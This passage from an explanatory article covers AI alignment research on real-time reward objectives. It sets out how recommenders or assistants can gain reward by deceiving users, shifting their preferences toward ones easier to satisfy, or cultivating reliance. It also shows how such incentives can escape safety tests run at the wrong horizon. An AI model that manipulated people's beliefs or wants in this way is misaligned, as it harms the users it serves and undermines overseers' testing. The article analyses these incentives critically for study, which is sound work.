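# Real-time preference satisfaction and the incentive to make people easier to please

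## What does it mean to reward an agent by what a person wants at each moment?

Real-time preference satisfaction is a standard for judging how well a machine serves a person. At each moment the machine receives a score that depends on what the person wants at that moment, and its total is the sum of these scores. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. People's wants change, and a machine that interacts with someone day after day can influence those changes. It can therefore raise its total either by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please.

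### Agents, rewards and preference states

Researchers usually describe such a machine in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program is called the *agent*. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number for how well it is doing, and it chooses actions to obtain a high total reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle most of these programs follow, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and then observes the next state and the reward. People count as part of the environment, so a music app's environment includes the listener just as a robot's includes the floor.

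A *policy* is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation, and learning is a search for a good policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, so one policy is better than another if it collects more reward on average, regardless of how it does so.

The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the agent takes into account. A music app with a horizon of one plays whatever is most likely to please now, while an app with a horizon of a hundred can play a dull song today if that leads to better results next week. *RecoMind* (2025) makes this distinction between two types of *recommender system*, the software that selects items such as videos, posts or products to show to a user. Traditional recommenders are greedy, meaning they show the item they predict the user is most likely to click.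 Recommenders that use reinforcement learning maximise the expected total reward over a longer run of choices.

The remaining term, a person's *preference state*, written θ (the Greek letter theta), is whatever in them determines how they evaluate an outcome now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define θ broadly enough to include beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. In practice, they treat a person's reward function today as the output of the best available method for learning that person's preferences, run today. If the method were run again eighty years later, some of the numbers would surely differ. Preferences can also change much sooner. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which hunger is enough to change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks.

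### The objective and its appeal

Carroll and colleagues write the *real-time reward objective* as an instruction to choose the policy with the highest expected value of this sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The large sigma means "add up", so the formula adds up the reward the person gives to what happens at each step, judged by what they want at that step. The letter t numbers the steps from 0, and H is the horizon, so a horizon of ten runs from step 0 to step 9. The reward function R takes the situation before the agent acts ($s_t$, the state), what the agent does ($a_t$, the action) and the situation that results ($s_{t+1}$), and returns a number. The small $\theta_t$ beneath R stands for the preferences the person has at step t, whatever they were before. If an app plays a pop song to someone who likes only jazz, the number might be 0. The same song in the same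 room might earn 1 a year later, when that person has come to like pop.

Textbook reinforcement learning uses the same sum without the subscript θ on R, because it assumes that the scale stays fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds this assumption in alignment methods that train towards a fixed set of values and in assistants that target a user's currently inferred preferences. If θ can vary, someone has to choose which version of the person's scale applies. Replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ scores every step by the person's preferences at the start, however much they have changed since. Replacing it with $\theta_H$ scores every step by their preferences at the end, including steps they disliked at the time.

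An engineer who treats the person's preferences as one more feature of the state, and keeps a single reward function, is still choosing an objective, though less visibly. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most straightforward reading of this approach is the real-time objective itself.

This choice has a lot in its favour. Only the present self lives through the present moment, so it seems natural for the present self to judge it. In an example from the same paper, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The real-time objective rewards the assistant for following the later request. Alice is the one who will eat the meal when it comes, and an assistant that held her to the earlier instruction would be treating her former self as her guardian.

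The objective also spares designers the awkward job of deciding which changes in a person's preferences are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with people whose moral judgements shift between rounds of feedback, separates legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might do better to ignore. Whoever makes this distinction imposes a view on the person. Real-time reward counts each moment's preferences at that moment, so no parent, company or expert overrules them.

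This kind of reward becomes a problem when the agent can influence what the person wants. If Alice's assistant were trained with rewards for her satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She would end up eating badly and being truly satisfied. According to the intuition about the present self, the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. That doesn't settle what the person should be like, so maximizing the sum of her satisfaction favours whichever version of Alice would rate her moments higher.

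### Why clicks come close to it

Recommender systems can end up with something close to the real-time objective without anyone having chosen it on principle. Engineers need a measurable reward, and they usually use *engagement*, meaning observable responses such as clicks, likes and viewing time. A click on Tuesday evening comes from the user as they are then, not as they were last year or will be next year. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward at each step reflects the user's feedback on the current recommendation and the policy maximises the cumulative total. A total of clicks therefore adds up momentary judgements, each made by the user's standards at the time. Carroll and colleagues conclude on these grounds that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise real-time reward,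 even where no θ appears in the code.

Clicks are a rough guide to what people want, since someone can click on a lurid headline and regret it a second later. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) criticizes most reinforcement-learning recommenders for rewarding clicks, viewing time or views and often neglecting satisfaction.

Recommenders also differ in how far ahead they optimise. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues wrote that most deployed recommenders still optimised engagement only one step ahead, but longer-run rewards are now in commercial use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a scheme running on several parts of Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that rewards deeper sessions and users' adoption of uses beyond their established interests. A system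 that picks items one at a time can also optimise further ahead than it appears to. Suppose it ranks videos by how long it predicts the whole session will last, as YouTube did in 2016, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, such a system converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would have found, though they add that real platforms are more complicated than the proof assumes.

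The recommender has no direct record of θ. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photographs. The system has identical data on them, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So the reward depends partly on interests that the system doesn't record, and its recommendations can change those interests by changing what people read.

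### A listener who likes rare jazz

The agent controls only its actions, but those can raise the sum through either part of the formula. They can bring about states that the person already likes, and over time they can shift θ toward *easily satisfied preferences*, which yield more reward for the same effort. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that some preferences yield more reward than others because more content may be available for them, or because they may be strong, and strong tastes produce more engagement. They also point out that ordinary engagement measures put no value on preference change, good or bad, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged.

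In a hypothetical example, a music app earns a reward of 1 for each session that pleases a listener. One listener likes rare jazz, but the app has little of it, so a jazz session pleases her 40% of the time. The app can please a pop fan 90% of the time. It can turn her into a pop fan by playing her pop for five sessions, each with only a 10% chance of pleasing her while her taste is shifting.

| Horizon | Serve the jazz lover | Convert her to pop |
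|---|---|---|
| 5 sessions | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| 10 sessions | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.0 |

Over five sessions, conversion is a bad plan because all five are irritating and the horizon ends before any benefit arrives. Over ten sessions, it is the better plan. The two plans tie at eight sessions, where the gains from three easy sessions exactly offset the losses from five irritating ones. The same reasoning gives a general condition for when the plans tie.

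The app can do this without a concept of taste. To the agent, the way a listener's preferences develop is one more regularity in the environment, like the hour at which she tends to log off. If a policy of playing a long run of pop collects more reward over ten sessions, the agent can learn it by trial and error even if nobody intended to convert her. This is roughly the warning that Kasirzadeh and Evans take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The agent might also fail to learn the policy. The sums in the table show which policy is best, but a learning program still has to find it. The first five sessions of conversion look like failure, and the program must go through them often enough to discover what comes after.

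Comparing 5.0 with 4.0 also assumes that the jazz lover's pleasure and the pleasure of the pop fan she becomes can be measured on the same scale, and that how well a life goes is the sum of its good moments. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists contest both assumptions. The first matters a good deal here. If a good jazz session meant twice as much to her as a good pop session ever would, serving her jazz for ten sessions would be worth 8.0, more than converting her to pop. A click count records 1 for a good session of either kind.

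### Pleasing, deceiving and changing

The app could also get a contented click from the jazz lover without changing her taste, by labeling an ordinary studio track as a lost recording by a player she reveres. She would enjoy the track because she believed the false label.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish this from conversion by using separate variables for the state of the world, the person's beliefs about it, and her preferences. The system's actions can affect all three. The app pleases a person when it changes the world to suit her preferences, for example by finding a good jazz recording. It deceives her when it changes her beliefs so that the world seems to suit her preferences but doesn't. It makes her easier to please when it changes her preferences until they suit what it has in stock.

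If the listener learned the truth about what she was hearing, her reaction would depend on what the app had done. If it had found her a good recording, she would still like it. If it had passed off a studio track as a rarity, she would stop approving, because the track was never worth much by her own standards. But if the app had changed her taste to pop, the truth might not change her approval. She already knows she is listening to pop, and she may like it even if she knows the app steered her there. Her sincere approval is therefore weak evidence that the app served her well.

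In practice, deceiving a person and changing her preferences overlap. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ partly because current methods for learning people's preferences cannot separate beliefs from preferences. They suggest that a designer who could separate them might score each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. That would remove the reward for the fake rarity but not for the conversion, which involves no false belief. Alice's assistant could soothe her by falsely telling her that fast food is harmless, or by getting her to care less about her health while she still knows the facts. Most real soothing would probably do some of both, which Kanwal and Tran allow for by letting beliefs and preferences depend on one another in their model.

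Changing someone's preferences isn't wrong in itself, either. As Kanwal and Tran observe, schools do it deliberately, and so do public health campaigns against smoking. They object to judging a system only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences, because that measure doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. A good jazz teacher also shapes what people want, and often leaves them harder to please. Under the real-time reward objective, an app with a small jazz catalogue would receive less reward if it made its listeners harder to please in this way.

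## When does changing the person pay better than serving them?

The music app got more total reward by converting its jazz listener to pop when it had ten sessions, but less when it had only five. When a change lowers reward at first, as hers did, it raises the total only if four conditions hold. The agent's actions must be able to affect what the person wants. Some set of preferences the agent can bring about must yield more reward than the current one. The change must last, or at least take little reward to maintain. And enough steps must remain afterwards for the agent to recover the reward it gave up while the person was changing.

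Some theoretical work assumes that the agent can't affect preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that plays repeated rounds with a person and sees only what the person does. The person's preferences may change between rounds, but their sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't make her easier to please. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally in the adaptive setting, where the sequence isn't fixed in advance.

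### What makes a preference cheap to satisfy

The jazz listener was harder to please because the app had plenty of pop and little jazz. A preference can also be easier to satisfy because the person's choices are less random. Suppose an app has plenty of dance music and ballads. One listener wants dance music every Friday. Another is equally likely to want either, depending on a mood the app can't observe. The app can please the first listener every Friday but the second only half the time. If it could make the second listener's choices as regular as the first's, it would double its reward from her without adding a song. Something similar may be true of groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that people who want much the same things may be easier to please together, so an AI system could gain by manipulating a society towards uniformity.

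The incentive to change people also depends on their standards. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant could get him to two by frightening him into aiming for three. By his original preferences, two units would be perfect, and his reward would rise from −1 to 0. But once he aimed for three, he would be anxious as well as disappointed, and would rate the same two units at −5. Under the real-time objective, the assistant therefore does best to leave him alone. The example is contrived, and the result here seems harmless. But the same objective can also reward an agent for lowering a person's target until he already meets it.

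Changing a person may also do no more than raise the marks he gives. In another of their examples, a person in his original state gives 5 when the agent does nothing and 0 when it acts on him. In an altered state he gives 25 and 20. Both versions of him prefer, by 5 points, that the agent do nothing. But each time the agent acts on him, he spends the next step in the altered state, where every mark is 20 points higher. Over three steps, the best plan is to act twice and then stop, which totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for leaving him alone. The agent has improved nothing that either version of him cares about. Someone who believes that marks given at different times are comparable could accept this result, but Carroll and colleagues count it as a reason to doubt the objective.

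### The break-even horizon

The comparison for the jazz listener generalises easily. Let conversion take k steps and earn a reward of c at each of them. Let serving the person as she is earn a per step, and let the converted person yield b per step, with b greater than a. Over a horizon of H steps, serving earns Ha. Conversion earns kc while it is under way and b for each of the H − k steps that remain, so it pays when

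$$kc + (H-k)b > Ha.$$

Gathering the terms in H on one side gives H(b − a) > k(b − c), and therefore

$$H > \frac{k(b-c)}{b-a}.$$

For the listener, k = 5, c = 0.1, a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, which gives 5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 8, the same tie found earlier. The app loses a total of 1.5 during the conversion and gains 0.5 in each session afterwards.

In this example, the break-even point depends most on how well the app can already please the listener. If she refuses every pop song during the conversion, c falls from 0.1 to 0, and the break-even point rises only from 8 sessions to 9. If her taste takes ten sessions to change instead of five, it rises to 16. But if a better jazz catalogue let the app please her 80% of the time as she is, conversion would need more than 40 sessions to come out ahead, because it would gain so little afterwards. On these numbers, an agent has much less reason to change someone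 it can already serve well.

The same logic applies to problems that don't involve preferences. *Multi-armed Bandit Learning on a Graph* (2022) considers an agent that moves between the nodes of a network, where each node has its own average reward. Once the horizon reaches a certain bound, at least one best route ends at a node with the highest average reward. The bound is the number of steps needed to get there, times the highest reward, divided by the gap between the highest reward and the next highest. With the listener's numbers, it is 5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 9, one more than the exact answer, because the proof allows for the agent getting no reward on the way.

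The incentive to change the person depends on how many steps remain. An app with a fixed ten-session relationship has to begin the conversion in the first two sessions, because from the third session on, eight or fewer remain, too few to make it worthwhile. An app that makes a new ten-session plan after every session always has ten sessions ahead of it. Carroll and colleagues distinguish these two meanings of "horizon", the length of the episode and the depth of planning, and show that they can lead to different optimal behaviour.

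Many agents have no last step. Their designers instead multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. A steady reward of x per step is then worth x/(1 − γ) in total, so serving is worth a/(1 − γ). Conversion earns c for k steps, worth (1 − γ^k)c/(1 − γ), and b ever after, worth γ^k b/(1 − γ). Multiplying everything by 1 − γ leaves the condition

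$$(1-\gamma^k)\,c + \gamma^k\, b > a.$$

The left side is a weighted average of the bad period and the good one, and a more patient agent puts more weight on the good one. Converting the jazz listener is better for the agent than serving her when γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.8 the average is 0.36, less than the 0.4 from serving her, and at γ = 0.9 it is 0.57.

### What counts as an influence incentive

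People's tastes change anyway, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues compare an agent's policy with the *inaction policy*, which does nothing and which they write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Without the agent, a person's preferences would follow one course or another, each with some probability. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for it does so:

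$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The app has an influence incentive only if every optimal policy changes the listener's tastes from what they would have been. Over eight sessions, serving jazz and converting her yield the same total reward, so at least one optimal policy leaves her tastes as they would have been, and the app has no influence incentive. Over nine sessions it has one, because converting her yields more.

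The definition is broad enough to include changes that the agent causes only as a side effect of following the policy that scores best. Other researchers use a narrower notion, a control incentive, which they identify using a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. *MONA* (2025) restates the test as follows: a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. In the listener's case, such a path exists as soon as today's song can affect tomorrow's taste and tomorrow's taste can affect tomorrow's reward, so a horizon of two is enough. Because the diagram has no numbers, it can show that changing her taste might be useful to the app, but not when. The break-even formula shows that the change isn't worthwhile until the ninth session.

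The inaction policy is easier to define than to identify in practice. A recommender that did nothing would show nothing, and in one of their examples Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. An influence incentive also doesn't prove that something is wrong. Kanwal and Tran hold that some influence on preferences is unavoidable, and if they are right, we still have to ask which influence the objective rewards.

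### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper uses large rewards and a short horizon. At each step, an AI system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to the system doing nothing and −100 to it showing him a conspiracy theory. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns 100 to seeing another conspiracy theory and −100 to the system doing nothing.

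Over two steps, influencing Bob yields −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, influencing him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30. This matches the formula. With k = 1, c = −100, a = 10 and b = 100, the break-even horizon is 200/90, or about 2.2, so influence first yields more at three steps. After that, the gap grows by 90 at every step, however much Bob objected at the start.

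Bob returns to his natural state after one step in which the system does nothing, so the system has to renew its influence at every step. The influenced Bob gives each renewal a reward of 100, so the system loses no reward by maintaining the change. Changing a person can therefore increase the system's reward even if the change isn't permanent.

One might object that the −100 is too small. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would be terrible for Bob, and would last longer with a longer horizon, his natural self ought to object more strongly as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets one Bob adjust his marks to override the other's. The influenced Bob could then raise his own marks, and the two would keep escalating without end.

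They also tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She values the nudge at −100 while tired, but values further nudges at 100 once energised. Many people would feel differently about Diana than about Bob, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. The break-even condition predicts when an agent will gain by changing someone, but whether the change is an improvement depends on facts about conspiracy theories and exercise that aren't in the rewards.

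### Why a long enough horizon settles the matter

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version in their Theorem 1. It applies to a person with exactly two possible preference states, the original $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and the changed $\theta_{\text{new}}$. The number of situations and actions is finite, and each action has one definite result. The preference change happens only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation that it can reach, and the change can't be undone.

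The theorem compares long-run averages. For a policy π that starts in situation s with preferences θ, let

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{1}{h}\,(\text{total real-time reward over the first } h \text{ steps}).$$

This is the reward per step that the policy settles down to. Write $s'$ for the situation just after the change, $s_0$ for the starting situation, and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ for the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

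$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) \;-\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) \;>\; \varepsilon.$$

If the changed person can yield more reward per step in the long run than the original person could under the best possible service, an agent with a sufficiently long horizon will always do better by changing her. The real-time objective therefore creates an influence incentive at every such horizon.

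The proof follows the same reasoning as the jazz example. In a finite world without chance, a fixed policy eventually enters a loop, so its long-run average exists. Reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps and incurs a fixed loss, which shrinks towards zero when averaged over h steps as h grows. The average advantage after the change doesn't shrink, because the advantage recurs each time round the loop. In the long run, the total lead over any policy that leaves the person alone exceeds ε times h, so each such policy falls behind beyond some horizon. The proof involves only finitely many of these policies, so none of them can be optimal beyond the latest of those horizons.

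Theorem 1 doesn't give the length of that horizon, which might be three steps or three million. It also covers only the case in which the changed person yields more, so it wouldn't apply if the best jazz service and the best pop service yielded the same.

### Chance, relapse and resistance

Theorem 1 makes strict assumptions, but simple arithmetic suggests that the listener example doesn't depend on all of them. If five pop sessions convert her only half the time and otherwise leave her a jazz lover, the app gains 0.25 on average in each later session instead of 0.5. It then needs six sessions to recover the 1.5 it lost, so it breaks even after 11 sessions instead of 8. If the conversion always works but wears off, and the app can repeat it, the app still gains over many rounds as long as her taste for pop lasts more than three sessions each time.

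Whether tastes wear off depends partly on the person. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people whose opinions shift as they click on recommended posts. Someone who always clicks can end up far from her original opinion, while someone who gradually clicks less drifts back to it. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a user who follows one strategy of gradually clicking less eventually stops altogether and loses whatever she enjoyed about the content. The strategy is better for people who care a good deal about keeping their original opinion. When she stops clicking, the recommender loses the reward that was supposed to make changing her worthwhile.

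Users also face a break-even horizon when they try to steer a recommender. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who opens a music service to hear calm music while working, but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. If she accepts whatever comes, the service gets more listening time by playing the singer and has no reason to play anything calm. She has to refuse the singer often enough to remove that advantage. If the distracting music would keep her listening twice as long, she must accept it less than half the time. With each refusal she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that below a critical horizon, the algorithm aligns her to its own objective instead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as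 an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten that horizon considerably. Her interests are fixed in this model, so the algorithm affects what she hears without changing what she wants. The model still shows that the outcome can depend on the user's patience as well as the agent's.

A cooking game in Carroll and colleagues' paper goes beyond Theorem 1 in a different way, since the person's preferences can move both ways along a scale. A robot and a human make soup together in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The human cares about the score and about which job she does. Her preference state θ runs from 0, when she enjoys only delivering finished soups, to 1, when she enjoys only putting onions in the pot. She gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion she adds and 1 − θ for each soup she delivers. Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she adds moves θ halfway to 1, and each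 delivery halves θ.

A soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a committed onion-lover can collect three points of enjoyment per soup, while a committed deliverer can collect only one. If the human starts at θ = 0, the real-time objective rewards the robot for blocking her way to the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions for the sake of the score. She gets no enjoyment from the first onion, 0.5 from the second and 0.75 from the third, after which θ is 0.875. The robot only blocks her way, without persuading or deceiving her, and her preference changes because she comes to like what she does.

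The example depends on the assumption that cooking speed doesn't affect the reward. A finished soup is worth 25 points, and the robot gains at most 2 points per soup from the human's new taste. If the blocking made them finish even one fewer soup, they would have to make about fourteen more to recover the loss. So a robot that had to hurry might well leave her alone in a short game.

Later work extends the same reasoning to a related problem. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI adviser that can act on the world only through a person who follows its advice. The fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice at step t is $\varepsilon_t$ (no relation to the ε in Theorem 1), and it changes according to

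$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message $m_t$ increases it, so flattering or dependence-building messages have a high η. If δ is 0.1 and η is 0.2 for every message, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice 20% of the time after one message, 34% after two and about 44% after three. Reliance grows gradually in this model and can fade, whereas Theorem 1 has a single irreversible switch.

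Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round gains by cultivating reliance once its discount factor passes a threshold. In his worked example, the best adviser cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, so a safety test on the shorter sessions would miss the problem. But a person can come to rely on an adviser without wanting anything different. In another of his examples, a driver who stops checking the directions still wants to reach the same place. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, so his result closely parallels Theorem 1 but does not generalise it.

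### When a longer horizon removes the incentive

Longer horizons are not always worse, and clickbait is the standard counterexample. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a misleading headline brings more reward than ordinary news at the moment of the click, but it disillusions the user, which lowers the reward from then on. An agent with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait every time. An agent that plans further ahead takes the later losses into account and shows news instead, though if the relationship has a fixed end, it will still choose clickbait at the last step because there is no later reward to lose.

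Here the inequality in the break-even formula reverses, because changing the person brings a high immediate reward but lowers the rewards that follow. Suppose, for illustration, that clickbait gives a reward of 1, news gives 0.6 per step, and a disillusioned user yields 0.2 per step. Changing the user then yields more than serving them only for horizons shorter than (1 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 2 steps. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and Carroll and colleagues report that the company tested the idea successfully.

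Influence can also be the better choice over a medium number of steps but not over very few or very many. In another of their examples, an agent must choose at the start between leaving a person alone, which earns 1 point per step, and influencing them, which it can't stop once it has begun. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually going below zero as the enthusiasm it creates wears off.

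| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from leaving the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. A designer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would see no influence and might wrongly assume that the horizons in between were safe.

Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the better choice keeps alternating as the horizon grows. The changed person yields 1 at every step, while the original person yields almost nothing at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence therefore yields more in total at every odd horizon and less at every even one. They don't expect to meet such a case in practice. It is consistent with Theorem 1, which requires the changed person to average more per step in the long run, because here both versions average 1. The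 theorem also doesn't cover the clickbait and fading enthusiasm cases, where the changed person yields less in the end.

A real recommender can influence people in many ways, each with its own break-even point. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait. This works, but with the longer horizon the system can learn to encourage addictive use, which yields even more reward. Shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait, so neither change solves both problems. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open empirical question whether recommenders in use learn harmful strategies that take longer to yield a reward.

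## What is user tampering, and how did a simulated news recommender learn it?

A recommender with a long horizon can benefit from encouraging addictive use. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied another strategy, which they call *user tampering*, in which the recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to get more engagement later. Their paper, which first appeared in 2021 and was published in 2023, uses a causal diagram to explain why a recommender could gain from tampering, and then describes a simulation in which a simple learning program did tamper. The result depends on an assumption about how people react to political posts they disagree with, and the evidence for that assumption is mixed.

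### From a recommendation to a later click

In this causal influence diagram, squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent facts about the world, and diamonds represent rewards. An arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides. Any other arrow shows that one thing may affect another.

In the simplest version, the recommender starts with a record $S_1$ of its past recommendations and the user's clicks. It makes a recommendation $A_1$, the user clicks or doesn't, and the record becomes $S_2$. The reward $R_1$ depends on the difference between the two records, so a new click earns a reward. The route from the recommendation to the reward is

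$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_1.$$

Designers want the agent to use this route because the agent then earns reward by recommending things the user already wants to click on.

But the record doesn't settle how the user will respond, as in the earlier case of the two students with identical clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add θ, which here stands for the interests that the record misses, and draw an arrow from $\theta_1$ to $S_2$. They also draw an arrow from $A_1$ to $\theta_2$, because what people read can change what interests them. They don't model how this happens, and the arrow marks only the possibility. The additions open a second route:

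$$A_1 \to \theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_2.$$

The first recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed interests affect whether she clicks on the second recommendation, and a click earns a reward. Longer routes pass through her interests for many steps before reaching a reward. If the designers also rewarded viewing time, the diagram would be more complicated, but the route through her interests would remain.

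### When a route becomes a reason to tamper

The second route gives the recommender what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's interests, meaning that controlling them is a means to reward. The definition uses a thought experiment in which the recommender shows someone a left-wing post, but her interests develop as if she had seen a right-wing one. If this would change the recommender's expected reward, its choice of post affects that reward through her interests.

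In symbols, let X be the variable in question, d a possible decision, U the total reward and o what the agent has observed. There is a control incentive over X if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

The left side is the expected total when X takes the value that d would give it, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. The path test for control incentives described earlier comes from this paper. The test covers a single decision, but we can treat a recommender's choice of its whole policy as one decision.

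A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so Kasirzadeh and Evans say the agent has an *instrumental goal* only if it can change the user's interests in a way that raises its expected reward.

User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some step. A learnable strategy is one the recommender might find, though it may never do so. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy π differs, in at least one situation, from the policy π′ that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. In the jazz example, tampering is learnable once the horizon exceeds eight sessions. The app exploits it if it plays pop to the jazz lover when the same app, trained on listeners whose tastes never changed, would have played her jazz.

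Carroll and colleagues define the broader influence incentive to include side effects. Suppose a news app shows a woman health stories because she reliably clicks on them, and the stories make her anxious about her heart. If the anxiety has no effect on her clicks, the app has no control incentive over it. But if every optimal policy would make her anxious, and she would have stayed calm without the app, there is an influence incentive.

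The definition of exploitation also covers policies that make use of their effects on people in harmless or even welcome ways. For example, a far-sighted recommender might avoid clickbait because clickbait would disillusion the user. It chooses differently than it would in a world where its recommendations had no such effects, so under the definition it exploits user tampering, although most users would be grateful.

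*Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) classifies user tampering as a form of reward hacking, but Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish it from tampering with a reward function because a click still earns the same reward and only the user's behaviour changes.

### Thirty posts and five users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small news recommender to find out whether a program would learn to tamper. In each session it shows one simulated user 30 political posts in sequence, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. A click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

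The program trained on five users, each with a starting probability of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These probabilities are the users' θ, and one rule changes them. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, whether or not she clicks on it, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and the centrist's probabilities stay fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 75% in the experiment because they thought it unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side. The formal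 rule in their appendix sets the cap at 100%.

The paper doesn't give the average value of the factor. Suppose, for illustration, that it is always 1.1. Seven right-wing posts would then raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to the 75% cap. The program would get an average of 0.7 clicks from those seven posts and 17.25 from the next 23, all left-wing, for a total of almost 18. Showing only left-wing posts would average 12. With k = 7, c = 0.1, a = 0.4 and b = 0.75, the earlier formula gives a break-even point of 13 posts, and the session is more than twice that long.

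A much weaker effect would also be enough. For the strong left user, a single right-wing post at the start loses 0.3 clicks but raises the expected clicks on each of the 29 posts that follow. The gain exceeds the loss if the factor averages more than about 1.026. So once Kasirzadeh and Evans had included a polarisation effect of any real size, anyone who knew the user's politics could get more clicks in their simulation by tampering. It was still uncertain whether a program given no information about the effect or the user's politics would discover the strategy.

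### How the program learned

The program has no access to θ. Its only input is six counts: how many posts it has shown from each source, and how many of each the user has clicked on. Over 30 posts, there are just under two million possible combinations of these counts.

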